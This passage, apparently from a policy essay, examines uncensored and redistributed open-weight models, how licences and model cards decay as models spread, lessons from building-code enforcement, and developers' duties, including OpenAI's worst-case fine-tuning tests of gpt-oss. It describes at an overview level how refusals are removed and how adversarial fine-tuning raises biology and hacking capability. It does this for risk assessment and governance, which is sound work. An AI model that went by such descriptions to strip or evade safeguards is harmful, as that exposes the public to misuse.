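A redistributor normally downloads the weights, converts them and uploads the result to a different account. The new repository contains a complete set of weights, so it works without the old one. In the invented example, if the hub deletes the anonymous person's page, the redistributor's compressed copy and any copies made from it stay online.

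An adapter still needs its base model, but that is usually the original developer's own release, which the hub has no reason to remove.

Copies also appear on other services. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, has an online library of downloadable models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. The instructions for 43% of them mentioned Ollama, while the instructions for 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. If a model were deleted from Hugging Face, many of these applications would therefore still have another source for it.

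The second-largest redistributor, with 936 of the copies counted, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs says the redistributor's models are still available as copies elsewhere. This is plausible, but the study doesn't report how many of the 936 remain available, or whether Hugging Face or the account's owner removed them.

The company also argues that changes affecting a few large redistributors would reduce availability more than action against the many people who make the originals. The three largest accounts hold more than half of the compressed copies, but removing all three would still leave about 3,960 compressed copies and nearly all the originals. Others could also take over the work, since compression needs little computing power. A removal order limited to one page would achieve little, though this doesn't settle whether hubs should have a legal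 duty to try to limit availability.

### Uncensored models in proportion

Uncensored models are a small share of published models. Hugging Face reported 2.96 million public model repositories in August 2026, up from 2.43 million at the start of the year, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The 12,182 uncensored models, including copies and merges, are 0.4% to 0.5% of those totals.

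Many of the 2.96 million models are not derivatives, however, so a count of derivatives alone makes a better comparison. The licence analysis in the 2025 snapshot by Laufer and colleagues covers 320,065 links between a model and the model it came from. This is only a rough guide to the number of derivatives, because a merged model can have several parents and many people who modify models don't record any. The later count of uncensored models is about 4% of the number of links.

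A comparison within Alibaba's Qwen family gives a similar result for a single date. 10a Labs' percentages imply roughly 3,700 uncensored repositories based on Qwen by early March 2026. That month, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, so about one in thirty was uncensored.

Even for Qwen, the number of derivatives depends heavily on the definition. Hugging Face's March figure rises above 200,000 if it includes every model tagged with the Qwen name. Constellation Research quotes 151,448 derivatives from the August report, while Fortune (2026) reports Alibaba's own claim of more than 300,000. The uncensored share would be even smaller under the larger totals.

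A small share of repositories could still account for a large share of harm, because one popular uncensored model could do more harm than thousands that few people use. Most published models get little use, whether or not anyone has removed their refusals, and 华尔街见闻 reports that 85.6% of those on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads. 10a Labs classified 411 of the GitHub applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group among all the applications.

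Chinese base models account for 38% of the uncensored repositories and Western ones for 57%. Qwen and Meta's Llama each account for about 30%. The Chinese share of new uncensored repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, then stayed between 43% and 51%.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Chinese models were the basis for 70% of all new derivatives by February 2026. That figure leaves out compressed copies and models with five downloads or fewer, so the two shares are not strictly comparable. But both fit 10a Labs' explanation that modifiers choose Qwen because it is popular and easy to obtain, and neither suggests that modifiers are singling out Chinese models.

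The size of the base models matters more for the laws on large developers. About 41% of the uncensored repositories have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. By the standard formula, an 8-billion-parameter model would reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk only after training on about 200 trillion tokens. It would cross California's threshold after about 2,000 trillion, forty times as many as the large model in the invented example was trained on. Almost all these small models must therefore descend from models that were exempt from the heaviest duties, so uncensoring removed no legally required safeguards. The small models are probably also less dangerous, since Dombrowski and colleagues found that refusals hid a smaller amount of harmful knowledge in smaller models.

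### Model cards get shorter as models spread

A model card is the document on a model's page that describes what the model does, how its developer made it and what its limits are. It is the main way for a modifier to learn which safeguards a model has. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They found that:

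- 99.6% had a model card;
- 85.0% had an explicit licence;
- 75.2% had safety-specific fields;
- 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, a list of things that users must not do with the model.

The third figure probably makes safety documentation look better than it is, because Chae and colleagues searched for safety information using keywords, some of them very general. Their list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers includes any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that only praised a model's coding capabilities could match. They also criticize many safety sections for giving only broad warnings, without explaining what the developer tested or when the safeguards fail.

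Among the top 500 models, nearly all of which have a card, the more popular ones did not have more safety documentation. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety-related keywords. The developer's identity mattered more, with Meta's and Google's cards using many such words and Qwen's relatively few. Cards are less common across the whole site. Laufer and colleagues found them for 67% of models, and *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* had earlier put the share below half.

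Information also disappears as people modify models. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's. Around 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which often means fine-tuning software produced at least part of the text. A shorter card isn't necessarily worse, since it may link to the original. But if the original developer warns in its card that fine-tuning weakens refusals, someone who finds only the redistributor's page may not see the warning.

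If the medical firm copies the original developer's card in full, it may publish refusal rates that its fine-tuning has made inaccurate. Chae and colleagues also point out that developers rarely disclose which other models generated their artificial training data or judged their models' answers. A modifier may therefore be unable to tell where a model's tendency to refuse came from.

### Licences change along the way

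Some licences, such as Google's for its Gemma models, require anyone who redistributes a model to pass on the licence terms. The Gemma licence also bans certain uses. Yet when a Gemma derivative has a different licence from its parent, the new one is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, standard software licences with no such bans.

Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in about 48,000 (15%) of the 320,065 links they examined, usually to more permissive terms. Some changes may have been lawful, and a few may only correct a label. But someone who modifies a model normally cannot grant rights that the original developer withheld from them. A company that relies on a derivative's licence label may therefore be breaking the original developer's terms without having seen them.

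A model can also be subject to several licences at once. DeepSeek's distilled models, for instance, have an MIT licence but are also covered by the licences of the models DeepSeek built them from.

### Why licences bind modifiers weakly

Even terms that stay with a model may have little legal force. About 61% of the top 500 models use permissive licences, which let people use, alter and redistribute a model for almost any purpose. Chae and colleagues explain that Apache 2.0, the most common, grants broad rights and sets out all the conditions for redistributing the work. A separate policy that forbids some uses conflicts with that grant, and a court might well give priority to the licence.

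Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but it releases most of them under Apache 2.0, and neither the model cards nor the licences mention the policy. Chae and colleagues therefore left it out of their count. Including it would nearly double the share of models with a use policy, to about 40%, but would not make the policy any easier to enforce.

Open-source licences depend on copyright, which may not cover model weights. Copyright protects works by human authors, while a training process computes the weights. Courts haven't settled the question, but Chae and colleagues, citing the legal scholars Henderson and Lemley, think protection is unlikely. If weights aren't protected, nobody needs the developer's permission to copy them, so the developer has to rely on a contract.

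A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose the original developer in the invented example makes everyone who downloads the model click to accept a ban on removing its refusals. The anonymous person accepts, then breaks the contract by removing the refusals. The redistributor takes the altered copy from the anonymous person's page without agreeing to anything with the original developer. If copyright protects the weights, the developer can still object to the copying. Otherwise, it may have no claim against the redistributor.

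Many downloaders haven't clearly agreed to anything either. American courts are generally reluctant to enforce terms that a website only links to, unless the user knew or had good reason to know about them. Chae and colleagues cite *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble*, a 2014 appeals court decision about a bookseller's website. A use policy that the model card doesn't mention is even harder to enforce.

Finally, the developer has to discover the breach, and it usually can't see what happens on other people's computers.

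Chae and colleagues name no developer that has enforced a use policy against anyone who modified its model, though a company could have settled such a dispute privately. The closest precedent they cite is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), in which an American appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source software licence could infringe copyright. That ruling helps a model developer only if copyright protects its weights.

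The policies' penalties are also hard to apply to open weights. A user who breaks Meta's policy for Llama 4 can lose their licence, and Google and DeepSeek reserve the right to restrict use, but neither step removes the weights from the user's computer. Such terms are more likely to influence the medical firm, which has customers and a reputation to protect, than the anonymous person.

### A proposed safety card and licence

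Chae and colleagues want developers to publish a "safety card" focused on where a model came from and how it behaves. The developer would name the base model, any merged models and any AI system that supplied training data or feedback. The developer would also describe the safety training, report how the model responded to harmful requests, and estimate how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards. The card would include a warning that its results apply only to that release, and anyone who modified the model would have to test it again and update the card.

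The template includes a question about whether the developer has compared the model's safety with that of its base. This would be a useful reminder for the medical firm, which could easily forget that check. It would have less effect on the anonymous person, who could leave the card blank or delete it.

Their proposed licence rewrites Apache 2.0. It counts fine-tuned and merged models as derivatives, and requires modifiers to state in the model card that they have changed the model. Modifiers who share their version must also pass on the licence and begin the new model's name with the original model's name. The licence incorporates a use policy borrowed from Llama 4, and allows the developer to end a user's rights immediately after a serious breach.

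This would remove the conflict between a permissive licence and a separate policy. The naming rule would also make derivatives easier to trace when their developers follow it. But the draft can't settle whether copyright protects weights. Its reference to the developer's "intellectual property or other rights" covers any rights that exist without creating new ones. The draft also doesn't ensure that later recipients agree to the terms, although Chae and colleagues suggest that hubs could ask people to acknowledge the terms before downloading.

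A developer that adopted all of Llama 4's broader use policy could have trouble claiming the open-source exemption in Europe. The exemption allows proportionate restrictions on grounds of public safety, but the policy also covers matters such as deception and failure to disclose information.

Chae and colleagues address several objections to their plan, including that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often burden companies without helping the public. They reply that model cards are for technically skilled readers, who can make better use of them. Many modifiers are such readers, but the template is several pages long, and a large share of modifiers now leave at least some of their documentation to software. Modifiers would be more likely to use a shorter form that covers only the base model, the changes and any new safety tests.

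Developers may also report only flattering results. Chae and colleagues recommend outside audits and checks by hubs, which seem realistic for a few hundred popular models but not for millions. Researchers might worry that use restrictions would expose them to legal trouble. Clear rules could reduce this uncertainty, but only if they allow work such as deliberately removing refusals to test a safeguard.

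Chae and colleagues accept that lawsuits will often be impractical and place more hope in reports from users, damage to reputations and action by hubs. They also suggest machine-readable records and digitally signed cards that stay with a model as it spreads. A signature could show that a card came from the original developer and had not been altered, but not that the safety results still applied after a modifier had changed the weights. They did not test whether better cards and licences reduce misuse, but they propose comparing misuse rates among models with more and less complete documentation.

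## What building codes show about informal construction

Building regulators have long faced a problem similar to the one modified models create. In many countries a strict code formally applies to every building, but families build much of the housing themselves, without the permits, professionals or inspections that the code relies on. Experience in these countries shows how safety rules written for large, visible producers fail to reach small ones, and what has helped to reach them.

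### How a building code works

A building code sets minimum standards for construction. It becomes law when a government enacts it, but Arendt, Hortacsu and colleagues stress in *Strengthening Building Code Implementation and Compliance in the Developing World* (2017) that enacting a code doesn't ensure that anyone follows it.

An owner normally starts by applying for a permit. Officials then review the plans, which an architect or engineer may have to prepare. Inspectors visit the site during the work, and at the end the authority may certify that the building is fit to occupy. *Building Regulation for Resilience*, a programme outline from GFDRR, a disaster-risk fund linked to the World Bank, lists permitting, plan review, site inspection and enforcement among the core functions of a local building department. The World Bank also counts professional registration and dispute resolution among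 the systems that make written rules work.

The permit application tells the authority that a project exists. Without one, nobody has plans to review or a site to visit. Inspection has to happen during the work because faults are hidden once the building is finished. Jones and Vasvani (2017), in *Compliance with the building byelaws and earthquake safety in urban areas*, cite an earlier researcher's remark that the difference between safe and unsafe reinforced concrete is "invisible". Similarly, a model's page on a hub doesn't show whether the model's refusals still work.

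A building can miss these protections if the owner never applies for a permit, the authority approves the building without checking it properly, or somebody alters it after approval.

### Houses that never enter the process

A magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Nepal in April 2015 and killed more than 8,800 people. The country had published a national building code in 1994, but Arendt and colleagues report that only about 11% of municipalities were implementing it, and that even there only a small fraction of buildings met modern standards. Most owners of small houses hired masons or small contractors directly, with little or no engineering advice. Nepal had no formal system for licensing or registering these builders.

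A building permit did not guarantee that a house was safe. In Kamalamai, a growing municipality southeast of Kathmandu, Arendt and colleagues list 200 new buildings with a permit and 100 without one. Local masons and contractors estimated that only 5% to 10% of recent houses could withstand an earthquake. The municipality issued permits but had not yet started to apply the building code, so it could know about a house without making it safer.

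*Launch of the AIS 410-23* (Andrade Pardo, 2024) reports that studies suggest as much as 65% of Colombia's housing stock is informal. That figure is not an estimate of how many houses would collapse. Most of these houses have load-bearing brick or block walls, and families extend them over the years as they can afford to. *Challenges and solutions in reinforcing self-built homes* (2025), a study of a settlement in Lima, describes self-building as widespread across Latin America, typically without permits, site studies or professional supervision.

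Poverty explains much of this. Kawasoe (2026), in *Why Do Some Countries Build Safer?*, compared housing in 150 countries and found that household poverty is the main obstacle to replacing fragile houses, such as those of mud mortar or unreinforced masonry. At the later stage of building robust, engineered housing, household poverty is no longer statistically significant, and national income, permit systems, inspections and the quality of institutions matter more.

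Kawasoe's data come from estimates of how each country's houses are built, not from inspections, and they show associations rather than causes. Income accounts for only part of the difference in housing resilience between countries. Indonesia and Viet Nam have almost the same income per person, yet 86% of Indonesia's housing stock counts as at least moderately resilient, compared with about 31% of Viet Nam's.

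### Buildings that nobody checks properly

In 2004, Lalitpur, next to Kathmandu, became the first municipality in Nepal to start a programme for applying the building code. Twelve years later, only about a quarter of its buildings complied. Some of the rest were probably older than the programme, but local officials and builders also described a serious shortage of inspectors, engineers and skilled masons.

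Arendt and colleagues surveyed 67 people at workshops in three municipalities, Lalitpur, Kamalamai and Bhimeshwor. In each, a majority said there were too few qualified staff to inspect buildings, from 52% in Kamalamai to 80% in Lalitpur. Only 43% of all respondents said inspectors visited after construction was complete. The respondents were not a random sample, but many were masons, engineers or officials with direct experience of the system.

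Staff shortages are one cause among several. Jones and Vasvani interviewed officials and others involved in construction in the cities of northern Bihar, one of India's poorest states. They found that cost, political interests, corruption and weak government capacity all undermined the building code. Complicated rules and low public awareness of earthquakes, which are often cited as causes in other studies, mattered less in Bihar. But in Nepal, survey respondents ranked lack of awareness among the most important obstacles. An information campaign might therefore help in Nepal but do little in Bihar.

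It also matters who pays the inspector. *Why Buildings Fall Down*, a post on abhaskjha's personal blog, describes an arrangement in Turkey under which contractors hired and paid the private companies that inspected their work. Jones and Vasvani cite research that found a milder form of this conflict of interest in Canada and Australia, where private inspection could be faster or cheaper but needed strong public oversight. Illinois's new law on advanced AI carries a similar risk, because each large developer will hire its own auditor.

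Arendt and colleagues found no studies showing that penalties ensured compliance. One possible explanation is that a fine has little effect on an owner who can't afford to comply. The lack of studies doesn't prove that penalties fail, and this explanation applies much less to a company that could comply but prefers to save money.

### Approved buildings that somebody alters

Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed factories, collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. According to abhaskjha, the owner had a permit for five storeys and added three more without permission. A government committee also blamed swampy ground, very poor materials and vibration from rooftop generators. Workers had reported severe cracks the day before and were told the building was safe.

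Unapproved floors are common elsewhere too. Workshop participants in Lalitpur complained that owners added upper storeys without realizing the danger. The original approval is a poor guide to such a building's safety because the engineer checked the columns and foundations for a lighter load. Once someone has fine-tuned a model, a safety test on the original is also a poor guide to its safety.

Only 10 of the 22 countries covered by GFDRR's *A Global Assessment of Building Codes* (2025) have code provisions on additions, alterations or changes of use, according to the World Bank's summary of the findings. Most of the 22 are low- or middle-income. In the other 12, an owner may still need a permit under another law, but the code has no standard for the altered building. Indonesia, one of the 22, is now writing a national standard for existing buildings. The American laws on advanced AI have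 a similar gap when an outsider modifies a model.

### Turkey's amnesty and the 2023 earthquakes

In 2018 Turkey offered an amnesty to owners of buildings that broke planning or construction rules. If an owner registered a building and paid a fee (3% of the property's value for homes), the state would treat the building as legal. Owners filed about 7.4 million applications. Turkey had offered many such amnesties before, so builders had good reason to expect that the state would eventually forgive a violation.

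The amnesty changed the legal status of these buildings without making them stronger. But it recorded many buildings that had been missing from official files, and a government could have used that record to decide where to strengthen houses first. Similarly, a register of modified models would help an authority find a copy but would not restore its safeguards.

Two very large earthquakes struck southern Turkey and northern Syria on 6 February 2023. Kawasoe reports more than 56,000 deaths and at least 230,000 damaged buildings across the two countries. According to abhaskjha, at least 75,000 buildings in the affected part of Turkey had received amnesties. That figure shows how common amnesties were, but not how many of those buildings collapsed or how many people died in them.

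Informal building was one of several causes of the deaths. In some places the ground shook harder than the code required ordinary buildings to withstand. Buildings that predated modern standards collapsed, and so did buildings with full official approval, in some cases because contractors had used poor materials or left out reinforcement and inspectors had not stopped them. The Lima study cites research that describes code violations in informal housing as a key factor in the collapses.

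Formal construction can fail badly even in a country with a strong building code. When an earthquake hit Kumamoto in southern Japan in July 2026, falling chimneys at a large paper mill killed nine workers. They were among 34 deaths in an early count from the *Learning from Earthquakes Significant Event Report* (2026), which volunteers from the New Zealand Society for Earthquake Engineering compiled within days.

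### What Japan's successive codes achieved

Japan offers some of the clearest evidence that a code can work where builders follow it. The country made its rules for wooden houses much stricter in 1981 and again in 2000. Two violent earthquakes in April 2016 then tested all three generations of houses in the town of Mashiki, near Kumamoto. Researchers recorded the damage to every building in the area around the town hall, on a scale with seven levels. Inoue, Mori and colleagues (2020), in *Status of wooden houses in Mashiki town*, give the number of houses at each level, and adding up the two worst levels produces these totals:

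| When the house was built | Houses in the survey | Destroyed or collapsed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 1981 code | 760 | 216 | 28% |
| Under the 1981 code | 828 | 74 | 9% |
| After the 2000 revision | 303 | 7 | 2% |

The code may not explain all of these large differences, because older houses have had more time to decay and many have heavy tiled roofs. The survey also covered only one small area, and the researchers judged damage from the outside.

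GFDRR also gives the widely used figure that 97% of the buildings that collapsed in the 1995 Kobe earthquake predated the newest code. This is weaker evidence than the Mashiki survey. If almost all of Kobe's buildings were old, most of the collapsed ones would have been old too, even if the new code had made no difference. The Mashiki figures avoid this problem because they show what share of each generation of buildings collapsed.

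A stricter code does not strengthen houses that are already standing. After the Noto earthquake on New Year's Day 2024, The Japan Times (2024) reported that 65% of homes in Suzu, one of the hardest-hit cities, were built before 1981. The share was 61% in the neighbouring town of Noto and 56% in Wajima.

Japan has tried to deal with this stock since 1995 under a law on strengthening existing buildings. According to NZSEE, owners of certain large buildings, including hospitals, schools, shops and hotels, must have them assessed for earthquake safety, and the results are made public. Owners of most private houses decide for themselves and can get grants, tax relief and technical advice. The law puts its firmest duties on owners of large buildings, as AI laws do on large developers, but it offers help to everybody else rather than leaving them out.

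Japan's solution would be hard to copy for models that are already public, because a developer can't repair weights that people have downloaded the way an engineer can brace the walls of an old house.

### What helped safety reach small builders

Simpler rules are one way to reach people who will never hire an engineer. Nepal's code requires professional engineering for large or complex buildings, but it allows ordinary small buildings to follow "Mandatory Rules of Thumb" and has separate guidelines for rural houses. A rule of thumb gives a mason a size or spacing to use, so nobody has to calculate the forces on each wall. The World Bank also concludes in its summary that simple provisions for small buildings can encourage safe construction and better compliance.

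Although the rules of thumb were simple, only 20% to 40% of respondents in the three Nepali municipalities thought they were highly effective. Some people also found the code unclear.

The Indian state of Telangana simplified the permit instead. Under a 2020 law that abhaskjha describes, owners of the smallest residential plots need no permission to build a house of one or two floors. On plots of up to 500 square metres, owners get immediate online approval if they certify that their plans follow the rules, and they are personally liable for false statements. The system handled more than 25,000 applications in its first seven months, which suggests that more people may apply when approval is quick. The number of applications doesn't show whether the houses are safer, which depends on somebody checking the certificates and punishing false ones.

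Colombia has had an earthquake code since 1984, and Andrade Pardo credits it with making formal housing less vulnerable. But engineers who tried to apply the current version to existing informal houses found it very hard to satisfy. So Colombia later wrote a separate standard, AIS 410-23, for informal masonry houses of up to three storeys. It gives ready-made solutions that owners can afford and lets them strengthen a house in stages when money is short.

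Colombia launched the standard in August 2024 and plans to use it in public home-improvement programmes. Andrade Pardo works for Build Change, a non-profit that helped develop the standard, and she reports no results yet. In the standard, Colombian engineers accepted partial improvements to many houses because insisting on the full code had left those houses with no improvement at all.

Lalitpur and Bhimeshwor introduced courses for masons, who do the building work. Builders in Kamalamai wanted trained masons to teach others, because they expected people to trust a local mason they already knew. They also pointed out that untrained masons charge less, which is a problem training can't solve. A homeowner who can't tell a trained mason from an untrained one will often choose the cheaper one.

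Costs and refunds can change that choice. GFDRR estimates that making a new building disaster-resistant adds about 5% to 10% to construction costs, whereas strengthening an existing building can cost 10% to 50% of its value. Bhimeshwor refunds up to half the permit fee when an owner completes a house that follows the code. The refund gives owners a reason to ask for the final check, but it is small compared with the cost of stronger construction.

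After the 2015 earthquake, Nepal's government went further and offered rebuilding grants that depended on following the code. Kawasoe cites a study in which 15.2% of rebuilt houses did not comply, partly because rural areas lacked engineers and some owners returned to traditional methods. The implied compliance rate of about 85% is remarkable for a country where most owners had built without any engineering advice, but it took a national disaster and a great deal of public money to achieve. The figure is not directly comparable with Lalitpur's one quarter, which includes old buildings.

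Customers can push businesses to meet safety standards when a government doesn't. After Rana Plaza collapsed, foreign clothing brands backed an agreement on factory safety in Bangladesh. According to abhaskjha, outside inspectors identified 132,000 hazards, and factories fixed 97,000 of them. Factory owners had a strong reason to cooperate because they could lose their buyers. A family building its own house has no buyers to lose, and neither does someone who posts a model anonymously.

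### Rules that depend on the size of an alteration

Some codes apply their current standards to an old building once an alteration becomes large enough. Under American flood-insurance rules, if improving a building in a flood zone costs at least half of the building's market value, the owner must bring the whole building up to the current flood standard, which can mean raising it off the ground. The International Existing Building Code, a model code that many American states use, adds requirements when the work covers more than half of the floor area.

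Suppose a house in a flood zone is worth $200,000 without its land. An extension costing $90,000 is 45% of that value, so the old part of the house can stay as it is. If the extension costs $110,000, it is 55% of the value, and the owner must improve the whole house. The reasoning is that an owner spending that much can also afford to fix the old defects, and that the authority should not let owners prolong the life of an unsafe building.

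A fixed threshold also gives owners a reason to stay just below it. The owner could build the $110,000 extension as two projects of $55,000, each worth 27.5% of the house. Some local authorities prevent this by adding up all the work done over several years, while others assess each project separately. An owner may also give up a useful improvement because it would require paying for all the others, or do the work without telling anyone.

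The EU's one-third test for modified models works the same way but uses training compute instead of cost. It is also unclear how the test applies to changes made in stages, as with the cost-based rule.

Tests of size share a more basic weakness: a small change can be dangerous. Removing a wall that holds up the floor above may cost very little and affect only one room. Besides using size tests, the International Existing Building Code forbids any alteration that makes a building less safe than it was, however small the job. Neither the American AI laws nor the EU's compute test has an equivalent rule, although removing a model's refusals is a small change that makes the model less safe.

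Such a rule is easier to apply to buildings than to models, because engineers broadly agree on how to calculate whether a floor will hold, while safety tests for fine-tuned models often give conflicting results. Someone who modifies a model could therefore follow the rule in good faith and still fail another party's test.

### Where the comparison with models breaks down

Building codes and AI safety laws both work best when the producer is visible and has an address, some money and a reason to cooperate. In the invented example, the funded laboratory meets these conditions, as a construction company would. The medical firm is more like a family adding a room, because it wants a useful result and may weaken something important without noticing. Simple instructions and ready-made tools could help it for the same reasons they help a mason.

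The anonymous person who removes a model's refusals has no real counterpart among informal builders. People who build without a permit want more space or a cheaper home, and they don't want the house to collapse. Most of them live in it with their families, so they have a reason to use good advice when they can afford it. Someone who removes refusals wants the safeguard to fail, and the people the altered model might harm are strangers, so training and advice would not help.

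This difference has exceptions. The owner of Rana Plaza put other people at risk, as does any property developer who sells badly built flats. Those cases are closer to a company selling access to a model with weakened safeguards, and inspection and liability suit them better than advice. Some people also remove a model's refusals for legitimate research.

The argument from poverty doesn't apply well to model modifiers either. A family may be unable to pay 5% or 10% more for a house, and a rule that ignores this will only lead more people to build without permits. Leaving a model's refusals in place costs no money, and few modifiers would have to go without a model if they were required to keep it safe. Checking whether fine-tuning has damaged the refusals takes time and some skill, which is a reason to keep any duties on small modifiers simple.

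An inspector can still find a house years after it was built, but copies of a model can spread to other hubs and private computers before anyone has examined it. Models are easier to inspect in one respect, though. Exact copies have identical weights, so a single test covers all of them, and anyone who downloads the weights can repeat it. Self-built houses all differ, so an engineer who has checked one knows little about the next.

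A strong earthquake tests every building in a town on the same day, and engineers can then record which ones fell, as they did in Mashiki. Kawasoe found that countries with more experience of earthquakes tend to have more resilient housing, especially where government works well. Misuse of modified models leaves a much poorer record than an earthquake does, so legislators can't easily learn which rules have worked.

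The most important difference is that partial compliance achieves less with models than with houses. If 850 of 1,000 families follow the code when they rebuild, most of those families are safer, whatever the other 150 do. When 850 of 1,000 modifiers keep a model's refusals, users of those copies get some protection against accidental harm, but anyone looking for a model without refusals needs to find only one of the other 150. Even a small share of uncensored copies, as among Qwen's derivatives, leaves thousands to choose from.

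Nepal's 85% would therefore be an excellent result for careless modification but a poor one for deliberate misuse. The methods that helped small builders build more safely are a reasonable guide to helping modifiers such as the medical firm. Whether someone who wants a dangerous capability can get it depends on whether the original developer left it in the weights and how hard it is to find a copy of the model that provides it.

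## Duties on the original developer

One option is to require the original developer to find out, before it publishes a model's weights, what the model could do after changes that other people will foreseeably make. If the danger were too great, the developer would have to change or withhold the model. SB 1047 would have required this in California. Current EU law comes closest, because providers must reduce systemic risk and the Commission considers what a model could do if its refusals were removed.

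Developers can easily foresee some changes. "Every open-weight model has an abliterated version of it," Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News. He sells protection against misused models and may be exaggerating, but any developer of a popular model can expect someone to remove its refusals. But nobody can predict the results of every large training run that a well-funded laboratory might later add. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) suggests a workable limit, which is to test a reasonable range of the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

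### Which duties work for open weights

Williams and colleagues list seven kinds of duty that a law could place on original developers to reduce the risks from modification. Many companies already carry out some of these duties voluntarily for models they host, but Williams and colleagues warn that many would be impractical for open models. The table shows how that warning applies to each duty.

| Duty | Example | Does it work once the weights are public? |
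|---|---|---|
| Testing | Find out whether modified versions are dangerous, and reduce the risk | Yes, if the developer does it before publication |
| Safety margin | Meet a stricter standard to allow for later improvements | Yes, if the developer applies it before publication |
| Information | Tell modifiers what the model can do and where it fails | Partly, since copies often lose their documentation |
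| Licence terms | Prohibit changes that weaken safeguards | Partly, since the terms are hard to enforce |
| Vetting | Refuse access to people who have broken the rules before | Only until one recipient shares the weights |
| Limits on modification | Prevent fine-tuning above a set amount of compute | No |
| Monitoring | Watch for dangerous fine-tuning and withdraw access | No |

The last two duties depend on the developer running the computers, so they cannot work when somebody fine-tunes a downloaded copy.

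Even on a hosted service, a limit based on compute would miss the most obvious danger. Williams and colleagues give the example of blocking any fine-tuning that uses more than 10% of the original training compute, unless the developer makes additional checks. The limit would be 3 × 10^25 FLOP for the model in the invented example. The funded laboratory would exceed it, but the anonymous person who removed the refusals used about a three-millionth of that amount.

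Suppose a regulator considers a score of 60 on a test of hacking ability too dangerous, and further training has raised the scores of similar models by up to 15 points. With a safety margin of 15 points, the developer could publish its model only if it scored below 45. Choosing the margin is difficult, however. Fifteen points would have been much too small for the 30-point gain Z.ai reported between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

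Companies might also try to avoid these duties through their corporate structure. Williams and colleagues describe a developer that sets up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on data the parent company is not allowed to use. They suggest that the law could assign responsibility to whoever has ultimate economic control over the work.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Before the release, it tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger one. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

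OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist training data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They first used OpenAI's own training methods to make a version of the model that almost never refused requests. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

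The researchers compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level in its safety framework at which a model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

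Removing the refusals did not reduce the model's general abilities. The additional biology training raised its scores on many tests, partly because the model had stopped refusing. It still scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's internal biology tests, and its lead on that test was one point. It did better than the other open-weight models on questions about faults in real laboratory procedures, but did not reach the threshold OpenAI had set from human experts' scores.

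Hacking practice helped much less. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early on a promising approach. None of the models completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would likely be detected.

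OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either field, even after this training. The company also found that existing open-weight models scored close to the altered version on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues report that these findings contributed to the decision to publish.

### What the gpt-oss test could have missed

The study probably did not find the worst that anyone could do with gpt-oss. Its training dataset was fairly small and contained no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software. The researchers also used simple tools around the model, although more elaborate ones have improved results elsewhere. They did not try putting back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, though they acknowledge that doing so might have made the model more capable. *Deep Ignorance* tested a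 similar attack on its filtered models, so a thorough test would include one.

Most of the questions were harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, and some results were too imprecise to rank similar models. The researchers also did not give the other open-weight models the same hostile training, so the comparison probably erred on the side of caution by overstating how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them.

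OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result and made the final decision itself, but it invited outside criticism. Three reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. One of the three, the non-profit testing organization METR (2025), explains that its review was deliberately narrow, with OpenAI considering only suggestions that were relevant to catastrophic risk and could be carried out within 14 business days. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran its own tests and found that the altered model was less reliable than OpenAI's o3 models.

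This process was more open to outsiders than an internal test, but the reviewers could not stop the release. A law could give a regulator that power, or require the developer to delay release until it had answered the reviewers' main objections.

The result also applies only to the methods available in 2025. Attackers can use better training methods on the same weights for years afterwards, and the developer cannot withdraw the model if they succeed. This is another reason to combine testing with a safety margin.

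### Testing since gpt-oss

It is unclear how many developers have followed OpenAI's example. Such tests were still uncommon in July 2026, and some companies may have run them without publishing the results. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which appeared in November, recommends treating worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before release. It also recommends that developers consider other changes, including compression, merging and direct editing of the weights. Testing only the version planned for release gives a minimum estimate of the danger.

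The EU's AI Act already requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. Williams and colleagues note that a Code of Practice sets out some of the Act's duties in more detail. But the size threshold could exclude models that should undergo a worst-case test, possibly including gpt-oss.

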